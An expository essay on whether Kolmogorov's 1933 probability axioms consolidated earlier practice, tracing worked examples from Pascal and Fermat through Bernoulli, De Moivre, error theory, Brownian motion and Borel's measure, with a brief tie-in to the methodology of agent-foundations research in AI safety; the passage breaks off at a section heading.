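# Kolmogorov's 1933 probability axioms: a theory built on existing practice, and what that implies for a theory of AI agents

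## What are Kolmogorov's axioms, and what is a consolidation?

Kolmogorov's axioms are six rules for assigning probabilities to events. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published them in 1933 in a German monograph, *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (roughly, "basic concepts of the calculus of probability"). Advanced probability textbooks now generally start from them or a close variant.

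When Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, gamblers, insurers, statisticians and physicists had been calculating with probabilities for centuries, and much of what they calculated was right. Their textbooks mostly began from the classical definition, which defines the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases that favour it divided by the total number of equally likely cases. According to Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, that definition was dominant for two hundred years. Kolmogorov wrote in his preface that the general viewpoint behind his axioms had been current for some time among certain mathematicians, who lacked only a complete exposition of it. The axioms still have a reputation as the start of the theory. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) states the usual view, that they gave probability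 the rigour of geometry or algebra, and Shafer and Vovk report that many students think the theory was "born full grown".

Kolmogorov's 1933 book may have founded probability theory, been a write-up of what practitioners already had, or been some of each. To decide, we need to know what the axioms contain and what it would mean for a theory to be a write-up of existing work.

### The six axioms

*Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (Kolmogorov, 1950), the English translation of the 1933 book, starts from a set of possible outcomes, which mathematicians now write as Ω. Some subsets of Ω count as events. F is the collection of events, and P(A) is the probability of an event A. In modern notation, the axioms are as follows.

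- Axiom I: F is a field of sets. If A and B are in F, then so are A ∪ B (at least one of them occurs), A ∩ B (both occur) and A \ B (A occurs without B).
- Axiom II: Ω itself is in F.
- Axiom III: every event A in F has a probability P(A), which is a real number and at least 0.
- Axiom IV: P(Ω) = 1.
- Axiom V: if A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).
- Axiom VI: if A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … is a shrinking sequence of events, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) tends to 0 as n grows.

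The first two axioms fix which events have probabilities. A weather model with a probability for rain and a probability for wind must also have one for "rain or wind", for "rain and wind" and for "rain without wind". Under Axiom II, it must also have one for "no rain", since that event is everything in Ω except the rainy outcomes.

Axioms III to V treat probability as a kind of size. Ω is like a sheet of paper with an area of 1, and events are like regions drawn on it. No region has a negative area, and two regions that do not overlap have a combined area equal to the sum of their areas. Mathematicians call a rule that assigns sizes to sets in this additive way a measure, so a probability is a measure whose total is 1.

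Kolmogorov motivated the same three axioms from frequencies. If an experiment is repeated n times and an event occurs in m of the repetitions, the fraction m/n is never negative. For Ω, which occurs every time, the fraction is 1. If two events cannot occur together and they occur m₁ and m₂ times, then one or the other occurs m₁ + m₂ times, so their fractions add. Axioms III to V are therefore the natural rules for probabilities that are meant to stay close to such fractions in long runs.

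The axioms deliberately don't explain what a probability is. Kolmogorov wrote that what the elements of the set represent doesn't matter in the pure mathematics, and he pointed to David Hilbert's axioms for geometry as a model. He proved the axioms consistent by giving the smallest possible example that satisfies them, a set with a single outcome of probability 1. He also called them incomplete, because different problems call for different collections of events and different numbers. This incompleteness is useful because it lets the same axioms apply to a fair coin and a bent one, even though their probabilities of heads differ.

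### Two tosses of a coin

The book's own first example is small enough to work through in full. Toss a coin twice. There are four outcomes:

Ω = {HH, HT, TH, TT}

Let every subset of Ω be an event. There are then 2⁴ = 16 events, from the empty set (the impossible event) to Ω. The event "both tosses agree", which Kolmogorov called a repetition, is the set {HH, TT}.

To get probabilities, choose four numbers for the four outcomes. They must be non-negative and must sum to 1, and otherwise the choice is free. Axiom V then gives the probability of any event as the sum over its outcomes. For a fair coin, with 1/4 for each outcome:

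P(agree) = P({HH}) + P({TT}) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

The classical definition gives the same answer, two favourable cases out of four. But a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time has no equally likely cases to count. The values 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16 for HH, HT, TH and TT also satisfy the axioms, and they give a probability of 0.52 that the two tosses agree.

Some wrong probabilities also satisfy the axioms. Suppose somebody reasons that two tosses can produce no heads, one head or two heads, and gives each result probability 1/3. The two tosses then agree with probability 2/3. Axioms I to VI allow this model, but tossing ordinary coins and counting the results rules it out for them.

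**Conditional probability** measures how likely one event is, given that another has occurred. The elementary formula is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0

Let A be "both tosses agree" and B "at least one toss is heads", so that B = {HH, HT, TH} and P(B) = 3/4. The two events share only HH, so P(A | B) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. In effect the formula discards TT and rescales the three remaining outcomes until they sum to 1 again. Kolmogorov pointed out that the rescaled numbers themselves satisfy Axioms III to V, which means that every theorem about probabilities also holds for probabilities under a fixed condition. (Conditions of probability zero need heavier machinery, since nobody can divide by 0.)

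If we condition instead on "the first toss is heads", the probability of agreement is (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2, the same as before. Two events are independent if P(A ∩ B) = P(A) × P(B). For events of positive probability, this is equivalent to saying that learning that one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. Three events can be independent in pairs but not all together, a point Kolmogorov took from the mathematician Sergei Bernstein. For example, any two of the events "first toss heads", "second toss heads" and "both agree" are independent, but the three together are not, because all three occur only at HH, which has probability 1/4, while the product of their probabilities is 1/8.

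A **random variable** is a rule that attaches a number to each outcome. Let X be the number of heads, so X is 2 at HH, 1 at HT and TH, and 0 at TT. To be a random variable, X must meet one condition: for every real number a, the set of outcomes where X is less than a must be an event. X meets this condition when all sixteen subsets are events. But if an observer hears only whether the tosses agreed, the observer's events are just ∅, {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} and Ω. These four sets satisfy Axioms I and II, but X is less than 1 only at TT, and {TT} is not one of the observer's events, so the number of heads is not a random variable for that observer.

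The **expectation** of a random variable is its average value, with each value weighted by its probability. For the fair coin:

E(X) = 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/4 = 1

An expectation need not be a possible value of the random variable. A bet that pays 10 euros when the tosses agree, and nothing otherwise, has an expectation of 5 euros. When a random variable can take infinitely many values, the sum generally becomes an integral, but the expectation is still a weighted average.

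### What the sixth axiom adds

Axiom VI follows from the other five whenever the collection of events is finite, so the coin example does not require it. A shrinking sequence of events drawn from a finite list, such as the example's sixteen events, must eventually stop shrinking. If no outcome belongs to every event in the sequence, the event at which it stops is empty, and the empty set has probability 0.

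With infinitely many events, Axiom VI no longer follows from the other five. Let the outcomes be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the events be the finite sets of numbers and their complements. Give every finite set probability 0 and every complement of a finite set probability 1. This is like a lottery in which each ticket has probability 0 of winning but some ticket is certain to win. Axioms I to V all hold. Axiom V is satisfied because two sets with finite complements always overlap, so it never requires adding 1 and 1. Now take the events Aₙ = {n, n+1, n+2, …}. They shrink, and no whole number belongs to all of them, so Axiom VI requires their probabilities to approach 0. Axiom VI fails because each event has probability 1.

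What has gone wrong is that the sizes do not add up along an infinite sequence: 0 + 0 + 0 + … is 0, and the whole has probability 1. Countable additivity is the requirement that they do add up. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are events of which no two overlap, and their union A is an event, then

P(A) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

Given Axioms I to V, countable additivity and Axiom VI are equivalent. To derive countable additivity from Axiom VI, suppose A is the union of non-overlapping events A₁, A₂, …, and let Rₙ be the part of A that remains after removing A₁ to Aₙ. Axiom V gives P(A) = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ). The remainders shrink and no outcome stays in all of them, so by Axiom VI their probabilities tend to 0, and P(A) equals the infinite sum P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …. For the other direction, now let A₁, A₂, … be a shrinking sequence of events with no outcome common to all of them. The slices A₁ \ A₂,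 A₂ \ A₃ and so on do not overlap, and Aₙ is the union of the slices from the nth onwards. By countable additivity, P(Aₙ) is the tail of a convergent series, so it tends to 0.

If a fair coin is tossed forever, no fixed number of tosses decides whether the share of heads tends to 1/2. The probabilities of finite stretches of tosses, combined with Axiom V alone, do not determine the probability of this event. Adding countable additivity determines it, and the value is 1.

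A field need not contain such events, so we need a sigma-algebra, which is a field that also contains the union of every infinite sequence of its members. Kolmogorov called it a Borel field. His book includes a theorem that any countably additive probability on a field extends in exactly one way to the smallest sigma-algebra containing that field. The probabilities for finite stretches therefore determine the probabilities of events that depend on the whole infinite run. In modern terms, a **probability space** consists of a set Ω, a sigma-algebra F of events, and a countably additive probability P with P(Ω) = 1. Textbooks now often combine Axioms V and VI, which leaves three conditions on P, and *On the evolution of the concept of probability* lists them in that form.

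Kolmogorov acknowledged that Axiom VI has hardly any empirical meaning that one could explain, because any process people can observe yields only finitely many events. He described infinite collections as idealised models. He said that he limited himself "arbitrarily" to the models that satisfy the axiom, because this restriction had proved expedient in "researches of the most diverse sort".

### Consolidation and theory-first

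Kolmogorov adopted the axiom because it had already worked well for the people using it. A theory supported this way throughout is a consolidation. It organises methods and results already in use, and people can check it against them. By contrast, a theory-first theory is written before its domain has a working practice, meaning repeated problem-solving in which people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Tossing coins and counting the results is a practice in this sense, and it shows that the model with three equally likely results is wrong.

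Calling a theory a consolidation does not demote it to tidying. The philosopher of mathematics Dirk Schlimm looked at how several mathematicians arrived at lattices, a kind of algebraic structure, and Schlimm (2008), in *On the creative role of axiomatics*, argued that axioms systematise what people know and can also lead them to notions they did not have. A useful test therefore has to ask about what came after a theory as well as what came before it. Four questions will do for the cases ahead:

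1. Were people already solving problems in the domain whose answers they could check?
2. Did most of the formal parts of the theory already exist?
3. Did the theory reproduce the answers that people already accepted?
4. What could people do afterwards that they could not do before?

A theory looks like a consolidation if the answers to the first three questions are yes. The fourth question is separate, because a theory that passes the first three may open new ground or change only the notation. The first three answers can also differ from one another. For example, a domain may have a long record of checked answers and still need mathematics that nobody has invented, or a theory may borrow all its parts for a domain in which nobody has yet solved anything. Most answers to the four questions will be matters of degree.

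Keeping the questions separate resolves some disagreements about the 1933 book. Shafer and Vovk call it "a synthesis and a manual", which mainly answers the second question. Gouvêa (2018), in his review *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* for the Mathematical Association of America, thought that Kolmogorov's preface probably understates the book's originality. Both views can be right if most of the parts were old and a few important ones were new.

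The distinction also matters in agent foundations, a line of AI safety research that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agents. Defenders of this research often cite theories that they say preceded practice. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) cites computability theory and the theory of quantum computing, both of which he places before the machines. The wiki page *How theory can help AI safety* adds Claude Shannon's information theory and special relativity. If these theories were consolidations of existing practice, they are much weaker support for writing a theory before the practice exists.

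## What could people calculate before the axioms?

In 1654 the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of a game that stops early. The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli had proposed in 1494 that the players in this "problem of points" share the money in proportion to the rounds each had won. Pascal and Fermat instead based the division on how the remaining rounds could turn out. Over the next three centuries, insurers, astronomers, statisticians and physicists also reasoned from possible outcomes in their own problems. Whether the 1933 axioms consolidated an existing practice depends partly on how well these people could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

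### An interrupted game

Pascal's example appears in *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* (Pascal and Fermat, 2009), an English translation of the surviving letters. Two players stake 32 pistoles each. They have an equal chance in every game, and the first to win three games takes all 64 pistoles. They stop when the score is 2 to 1.

Pascal considered what could happen in the next game. If the leader wins, he takes all 64 pistoles. If he loses, the score is 2 to 2 and each player takes back 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32 pistoles and has an even chance of the other 32, so he should get 32 + 16 = 48 and his opponent 16. Pacioli's rule would have given the leader only 42⅔.

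Each answer can then be used to calculate the leader's share at an earlier score. At 2 to 0, the next game leads either to 64 pistoles or to the position worth 48, so that share is halfway between them, 56. At 1 to 0, it is halfway between 56 and 32, which is 44.

Fermat counted combinations. From a score of 2 to 1, two more games are always enough to decide the winner. The leader can win both, only the first, only the second, or neither. He takes the stakes in three of these four cases, so his share is three quarters of 64, which is again 48. The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected that this method counts a second game even when the leader wins the first and the players would stop. Pascal answered that playing on would make no difference. Once one player has three wins, too few games are left in the count for the other to catch up.

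Pascal and Fermat briefly seemed to disagree about games with three players. Suppose the first player needs one more win and the other two need two each. Three more games are always enough to decide the winner, and they have 27 possible outcomes. Pascal thought that Fermat's method would count some of these as wins for two players, for example when the first player wins one game and the third player wins the next two. Splitting the money in such cases gave shares of 16, 5½ and 5½ out of 27, but Pascal's own method gave 17, 5 and 5. Fermat replied that games after the first player's win don't count, so his method also gave 17, 5 and 5. He then confirmed the first player's share without including games that would never be played, by adding the chances that he wins at the first, second or third game: 1/3 + 2/9 + 2/27 = 17/27. Pascal accepted this in October.

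Pascal and Fermat had no known answers to check their results against, but their two different methods gave the same numbers, and they could trace the one apparent discrepancy to a mistake. "Truth is the same in Toulouse as in Paris", Pascal wrote. Although the fairness of a division can't be observed, anyone can check the calculated odds by resuming many games from a score of 2 to 1 and counting how often the leader wins.

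Calculation could sometimes reveal differences that were hard to notice in play. The Chevalier de Méré, the gambler who had put these questions to Pascal, knew that a bet on at least one six in four throws of a die is favourable. Its probability is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 0.518. He expected a bet on at least one double six in 24 throws of two dice to be equally good, because 24 is to 36 as 4 is to 6. But its probability is 1 − (35/36)²⁴, or about 0.491, so the bet loses in the long run. According to Sheynin (2017), in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay*, either gamblers could detect such a small difference at the table, or de Méré had calculated the two probabilities and could not see why they differed. A player would need about 13,000 rounds before the results alone made it reasonably clear that the second bet loses.

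### Counting equally likely cases

Pascal and Fermat had no definition of probability, and the word does not occur in their surviving letters. The classical definition, which rests on counting equally likely cases, came later. Jacob Bernoulli formulated it in his *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713, and five years afterwards Abraham De Moivre did the same in *The Doctrine of Chances*. De Moivre derived two rules from this definition, and Shafer and Vovk set out both derivations.

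Suppose there are N equally likely cases, of which a favour event A and b favour event B. If A and B cannot both happen, no case favours both, so a + b cases favour one or the other:

P(A or B) = (a + b)/N = a/N + b/N = P(A) + P(B)

This is the addition rule. For the multiplication rule, A and B may happen together, and c is the number of cases that favour both. Then

P(A and B) = c/N = (a/N) × (c/a)

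The first factor is the probability of A. The second is the share of A's cases that also favour B, which is the probability of B once A has happened.

For example, there are 52 × 51 = 2,652 ways to draw two cards in order from a full pack. The first card is an ace in 4 × 51 = 204 of them, and both cards are aces in 4 × 3 = 12. The probability of two aces is therefore 204/2,652 × 12/204, or 1/13 × 1/17 = 1/221.

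De Moivre's addition rule became Kolmogorov's Axiom V, and De Moivre's multiplication rule is a rearrangement of Kolmogorov's formula for conditional probability. De Moivre could prove the addition rule from his definition of probability, whereas Kolmogorov assumed it. The leading textbooks in France, Russia and Germany still gave De Moivre's arguments around 1900.

### Bernoulli's theorem

Counting cases works for cards and dice, but Bernoulli also wanted probabilities for plagues and lifespans. Nobody can list the equally likely cases in which a young man outlives an old one. In his diary, Bernoulli took the probability of plague in a given year to be the fraction of years with plague over a long period. He then wanted a proof that such frequencies can be trusted.

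The proof is in the fourth part of *Ars Conjectandi*, which Sheynin translated into English as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (Bernoulli, 2005). Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials and happens X times. Bernoulli showed that, for any margin ε above 0 and any number c, however large, some number of trials is enough to ensure that

P(|X/n − p| > ε) < 1/(c + 1)

Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, writes the theorem this way in modern notation. In words, with enough trials the observed frequency will very probably be close to the probability, and more trials allow a closer match or greater certainty.

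Bernoulli also calculated how many trials are enough to make the observed frequency likely to fall close to p. For p = 3/5, he wanted odds of 1,000 to 1 that the frequency would be within 1/50 of p. His answer was 25,550 trials, which a Mathematical Association of America (MAA) review of his book calls much larger than necessary. In 1846 the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev published a formula that reduces the number to 12,242. De Moivre had already found a better method in 1733. He used a bell-shaped curve, now called the normal curve, that closely approximates the probabilities of X when n is large, and it gives about 6,500 trials. Seneta later used modern software to find the smallest sufficient number, 6,491.

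Bernoulli's formula required the probability p, which an observer of plagues doesn't know. With De Moivre's curve, the number of trials needed depends on p only through p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Taking 1/4 as the worst case, 6,767 trials are enough for the same margin and odds, whatever p is. People could then decide how many observations to collect before they knew p.

The approximation was also accurate for a fixed number of trials. Jacob's nephew Nicolaus Bernoulli considered 14,000 births, each with probability 18/35 of being a boy, and asked how likely it was that between 7,037 and 7,363 would be boys. Pierre-Simon Laplace later used the approximation to get 0.9945, and the exact value is 0.9943.

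### Annuities

A life annuity pays a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies, so its fair price depends on how long people live. De Moivre simplified a mortality table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had compiled. He assumed that deaths are spread evenly between the ages of 12 and 86, so that of 74 people alive at 12, one dies each year until none are left.

Under this rule, a 36-year-old has at most 50 years to live and on average 25. The probability of being alive after k years is 1 − k/50. Suppose an annuity pays 100 pounds at the end of each year of the buyer's life and money earns 5 per cent a year. A guaranteed payment of 100 pounds in ten years would be worth 61.39 pounds today. The buyer has a probability of 0.8 of being alive to collect it, so the tenth payment adds 49.11 pounds to the price. Adding up the values of all the payments gives a price of about 1,233 pounds.

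De Moivre also had formulas for two lives, which a seller needs if the payments continue only while both people live, or pass from one to the other. If the other person is 56 and has at most 30 years left, the 36-year-old will outlive them with probability 1 − 30/(2 × 50) = 0.7. Both will be alive for 12 years on average.

These prices could be checked against records of deaths. A seller of annuities lost money if customers outlived the life table, and a statistician could compare the table with newer records. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé did so in France in 1837, and according to Seneta his work forced insurers to abandon Duvillard's table for Deparcieux's. The insurers changed the numbers they used but kept the same rules for combining probabilities.

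Where there was no such record, the calculations were less successful. Nicolaus Bernoulli's law dissertation of 1709 calculated average lifespans and annuity values, but also the probability that testimony is true. Jacob had hoped to extend the theory to civil, moral and economic questions, and he suggested that judges be told whether 0.99 or 0.999 of certainty was enough. Sheynin remarks that hardly anybody put this into practice. I find the contrast with annuities instructive because the same men used the same rules for both, but no court kept a register of true and false testimony that anyone could have used to correct their calculations.

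### Measurements, births and dice

When astronomers and surveyors measured the same quantity repeatedly, they got slightly different results, and they needed to know how far to trust the average. The theory of errors deals with this problem, and Sheynin regards it as one of the most important chapters of probability from the mid-18th century to the 1920s.

Suppose a single sighting of a star has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 seconds of arc, and an astronomer averages 16 independent sightings. The typical squared errors of independent sightings add, so the sum of the sightings has a typical squared error of 16 × 4 = 64, and a typical error of 8 seconds. Dividing by 16 gives the average a typical error of 0.5 seconds, a quarter of the error of a single sighting. Averaging reduces only errors that vary from sighting to sighting. An error shared by every sighting, such as one caused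 by a misaligned telescope, stays the same size in the average.

The theory also predicted how often errors of different sizes should occur, and in 1818 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel compared these predictions with real observations. In one set of 470 observations by James Bradley, the normal curve fit small errors very well, with 95 predicted below a tenth of a second and 94 observed. The fit was a little worse for large errors, with 5 predicted above one second and 8 observed.

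Statisticians applied the same mathematics to populations. In 1712 the physician John Arbuthnot reported that more boys than girls had been christened in London in each of 82 successive years. If a majority of boys and a majority of girls were equally likely each year, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁸², or about 2 in 10²⁵. Arbuthnot concluded that divine providence was at work. His calculation ruled out even chances, but left open the simpler explanation that each birth is a matter of chance, with odds of about 14 to 13 in favour of a boy. In 1845 Chebyshev did something more useful and estimated the probability of a boy. From 110,312 boys among 215,599 French births, he calculated a probability of 0.99997 that it lay between 0.50715 and 0.51615.

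By the early 20th century statisticians had general methods for testing a hypothesis against data. The British zoologist Walter Weldon recorded 26,306 throws of twelve dice, or 315,672 results, and counted 106,602 fives and sixes. The statistician R. A. Fisher analysed the record in his textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925). Fair dice should give 105,224 fives and sixes, a third of the total, which is 1,378 fewer than Weldon counted. The standard deviation for fair dice is √(315,672 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 265, so the excess is 5.2 standard deviations. With fair dice, a deviation at least that large would occur about once in five million such experiments, so Weldon's dice were almost certainly biased.

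Statisticians could test their methods on cases where they already knew the answer. William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who published as "Student", tested his formula for averages of very small samples this way in 1908. He wrote the measurements of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffled them and dealt them into 750 samples of four. The sample averages scattered around the known average of all 3,000 much as his formula predicted.

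### Molecules and prices

The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used probability in the 1870s to explain why gases spread out and never gather back together. If a box has 100 molecules in its left half and the partition is removed, each molecule is soon as likely to be on the left as on the right, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely arrangements. Only one of them has every molecule on the left, so the probability of that is about 8 in 10³¹. The probability that between 40 and 60 molecules are on the left is about 0.96. A real box of gas has so many more molecules that any visible imbalance is extremely improbable.

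Boltzmann connected such counts with entropy, a quantity that physicists already calculated from heat and temperature. In the form that Max Planck later gave it, his formula is S = k log W, where S is the entropy, W the number of microscopic arrangements and k a constant. Doubling the volume gives each of the N molecules twice as much room, which multiplies W by 2ᴺ and raises the entropy by Nk log 2. For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) that is 5.76 joules per kelvin. The older theory of heat gives the same figure without using molecules, so physicists could check the count against a theory they had already tested with engines and thermometers.

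Brownian motion, the erratic movement of tiny grains in a liquid, led to another calculation of this kind. Suppose a grain moves a distance s to the left or right at each step, with equal probability. If it is now at x, its squared distance from the start will be (x + s)² or (x − s)² after the next step, and the average of these is x² + s². Every step therefore adds s² to the average squared distance. After n steps the average is ns² and the typical distance is s√n, so a grain typically takes four times as long to get twice as far.

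Louis Bachelier, a student of Henri Poincaré, had applied this reasoning to the Paris stock exchange in his 1900 thesis. If bond prices move this way, the price of a simple option (a right to buy later at today's price) should grow with the square root of its duration, so an option that runs four times as long should cost twice as much. Bachelier could compare his results with prices traders had quoted.

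Albert Einstein reached the same law for grains in 1905 and used physics to calculate how far they move. For a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at 17 °C, he predicted a typical displacement along one direction of 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre in a second, and about 6 thousandths in a minute. The French physicist Jean Perrin tracked grains under a microscope a few years later and confirmed the law. He also used his measurements to calculate the number of molecules in a mole, and his result agreed with those from quite different experiments. Neither Bachelier nor Einstein had rigorously constructed the random paths they described. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener did this in the 1920s.

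### What troubled the users

In the classical definition, "equally likely" seems to mean "equally probable", so the definition explains probability in terms of probability. It also gives no help in choosing the cases, so it cannot rule out the mistaken model in which two coin tosses have three equally likely results.

Shafer and Vovk think the classical foundation can be defended. In 1922 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard treated perfect equality between cases as a mathematical assumption that nobody can verify. When someone empties a cup of sand, one grain may be slightly more likely than another to hit the ground first, but a calculation that assumes they are equally likely can still be good enough. On this view, the circularity is a fault in the definition of probability but does little harm to calculations that people can check against frequencies. It does more harm where they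 have no frequencies. Laplace and Chebyshev treated all possible values of an unknown probability as equally likely before looking at the data, and the English logician George Boole objected to using equal probabilities to express ignorance.

Unequal chances were more a practical difficulty than a conceptual one. In a manuscript from the 1660s, Isaac Newton mentioned an irregular die and suggested that one could find out how much more easily one face comes up than another. Insurers had no equally likely cases, so they took their probabilities from records. They kept the two rules but quietly dropped the definition from which De Moivre had derived them. Two American textbooks of the 1920s went further and derived the rules from limiting frequencies.

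Continuous quantities needed another repair. Newton's manuscript also has a ball falling on a circle with two sectors whose areas are in an irrational ratio, so that no count of equal cases can give the odds. The solution was to compare areas instead of counts, and by the 19th century this "geometric probability" was part of the classical theory. But there can be more than one quantity to treat as uniform. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked in 1889 about a chord drawn at random in a circle. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the same circle? If we pick the two ends at random on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. If we pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, it is 1/2. Both answers are correct, for two different ways of drawing a chord, and anyone with a pencil and some patience can confirm each of them. (Bertrand's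 similar puzzle about points on a sphere caused deeper trouble, and Kolmogorov took it up in 1933.)

Infinite expectations were harder to dismiss. In a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli invented, later known as the Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 coin if heads comes on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expectation, so the total is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay much to play. The naturalist Buffon had the game played 2,048 times and found an average prize of 4.9 coins. The arithmetic was right, but the expectation could not always be treated as a fair price. Mathematicians proposed several remedies, such as ignoring very unlikely prizes or valuing money by its usefulness to the player.

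### Bertrand's three boxes

Another of Bertrand's puzzles shows how well experts could manage without new foundations. Three identical boxes each have two drawers, with a medal in each drawer. Box A has two gold medals, Box B has two silver medals, and Box C has one of each. We choose a box at random, so the probability that it is Box C is 1/3. We then open one of its drawers at random. If we find gold, the box must be A or C, and if we find silver, it must be B or C. Either way two boxes are left, and Box C seems to have a probability of 1/2. But it makes no sense that opening a drawer should raise the probability from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever we find inside.

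Bertrand himself rejected the answer 1/2, and Poincaré explained what was wrong with it. He labelled the drawers α and β, which gives six equally likely cases for the drawer we open:

| Box | Drawer α | Drawer β |
|---|---|---|
| A | gold | gold |
| B | silver | silver |
| C | gold | silver |

Three of the six cases have a gold medal: both drawers of Box A and drawer α of Box C. Only one of these three is in Box C, so the probability that we chose Box C is still 1/3 after we find gold. The same count gives 1/3 for silver. The mistake was to treat the two remaining boxes as equally likely, when Box A produces a gold medal every time and Box C only half the time. In 600 trials we expect gold about 300 times, 200 of them from Box A and 100 from Box C.

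Shafer and Vovk draw a general rule from Poincaré's solution. If the original cases are detailed enough to describe whatever we might learn later, the cases that remain after we learn it are still equally likely. The rule belongs entirely to the classical theory. Some people found it hard to apply, and confusion over Bertrand's puzzles added to the dissatisfaction with that theory. But similar puzzles still confuse people today, long after the axioms replaced it.

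British statisticians mostly left these questions alone. They thought the classical theory relied too much on assumptions made before any data were collected, and preferred to reason directly about frequencies. The most theoretical works Karl Pearson recommended to his students were a few elementary textbooks. Yet he and Fisher made Britain the leader in mathematical statistics, which shows that good statistics could be done without firm foundations. Britain produced little new mathematics of probability in the same period, so its example doesn't show whether that mathematics could also advance without them.

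The mathematicians were less comfortable. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov complained that Bertrand's textbook had two chapters on Bernoulli's theorem but no strict statement or proof of it. David Hilbert had already asked for axioms in his 1900 list of open problems.

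## Where did the parts of the 1933 system come from?

The addition rule and the formula for conditional probability came from De Moivre and were already old when Hilbert asked for axioms in 1900. Most other parts of the 1933 system did not exist yet, and the people who developed them were often working on something other than probability. Shafer and Vovk trace countable additivity, the integral Kolmogorov used to define expectations, and the idea of measuring subsets of an arbitrary set to mathematicians who published between 1898 and 1930.

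### Borel's measure and Lebesgue's integral

The French mathematician Émile Borel came to measure through complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. In his 1894 doctoral thesis, he studied infinite series that fail to converge at certain points of a closed curve. These points are dense, meaning that every stretch of the curve, however short, contains some of them. Borel found that he could cover them all with an infinite sequence of intervals whose total length was as small as he liked. The series converges almost everywhere else on the curve, so the functions can be extended into the region inside it, which mathematicians had concluded was impossible.

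The fractions between 0 and 1 show how such a covering works. They are dense too, but we can write them in a list: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. If we put an interval of length 1/20 around the first, one of length 1/40 around the second, and keep halving the length, the intervals cover every fraction and their total length is 1/20 + 1/40 + 1/80 + … = 1/10. We can make the total as small as we like by starting with a shorter interval, so the only sensible length for the set of fractions is 0. If we use only finitely many intervals to cover the fractions, their total length must be at least 1.

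Earlier theories of length, by Giuseppe Peano and Camille Jordan, used only finite collections of intervals. Borel's 1898 theory extended the addition of lengths to infinite sequences. Countable additivity therefore began as a property of length, with no connection to chance.

In 1901, Henri Lebesgue announced a new integral built on Borel's idea. The older integral cuts the area under a graph into thin vertical strips. Lebesgue instead grouped the points where a function has roughly the same value, measured the size of each group, and added up value times size. The older method fails for the function that is 1 at every fraction and 0 everywhere else, because every vertical strip contains points of both kinds and so has no definite height. Lebesgue's method gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. An expectation has the same form, with probabilities in place of sizes. Kolmogorov wrote in his preface that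 this analogy was clear after Lebesgue.

### Tossing a coin forever

In 1909 Borel applied the new theory to coin tossing. By his strong law of large numbers, the share of heads in an endless run of tosses tends to 1/2 with probability 1. Bernoulli's theorem deals with only one number of tosses at a time, so it doesn't rule out that the share in a single endless run keeps straying from 1/2, at ever rarer moments, without settling.

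No finite number of tosses can decide whether the share of heads tends to 1/2, because whatever the first million tosses are, the share may or may not tend to 1/2 as the tosses continue. The share tends to 1/2 if, for each of the margins 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, there is some toss after which it always stays within that margin of 1/2. The event therefore combines infinitely many simpler events.

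A modern proof uses countable additivity twice. For a fair coin, the probability that the share of heads is more than 1/10 away from 1/2 after n tosses is at most 2e^(−n/50). Adding these bounds for n = 1,000 and all later tosses shows that the probability of the share ever being outside this margin from the thousandth toss on is at most about 2 in 10 million. Starting later makes the sum as small as we like, so the probability that the share is outside the margin infinitely often is 0. The same argument works for the margins 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, and adding up these zero probabilities gives 0 again. Axiom V covers only finite sums, so it justifies neither of these infinite additions.

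The bounds also have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a very short proof of Bernoulli's theorem, yields only a bound of 25/n for the same margin, and 25/1,000 + 25/1,001 + … is infinite. This is one reason the strong law is harder to prove than Bernoulli's theorem.

Borel was reluctant to use countable additivity for probabilities. He asserted that measure theory could establish his result, but instead gave an imperfect proof that took limits as the number of trials grew. He saw no logical absurdity in infinitely many zero probabilities adding up to more than zero. He also doubted that anyone could choose a real number at random, since most real numbers cannot be individually defined. Georg Faber in 1910 and Felix Hausdorff in 1914 used measure theory to prove the result rigorously. The Italian mathematician Francesco Cantelli rediscovered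 the result in 1916 and 1917, without citing Borel, and extended it from coin tosses to averages of other bounded quantities.

*The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) quotes a 1937 verdict by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. He thought that all the elements needed for the axioms had come together in 1909, and that Kolmogorov's achievement was to assemble them and take responsibility for saying that nothing more was needed. This gives Borel fair credit for the rules for adding probabilities. But in 1909 mathematicians still applied countable additivity only to lengths, areas and volumes, while the 1933 axioms apply to any set of outcomes. Fréchet himself contributed to that change, but modestly left this out of his verdict.

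### Coin tosses as lengths

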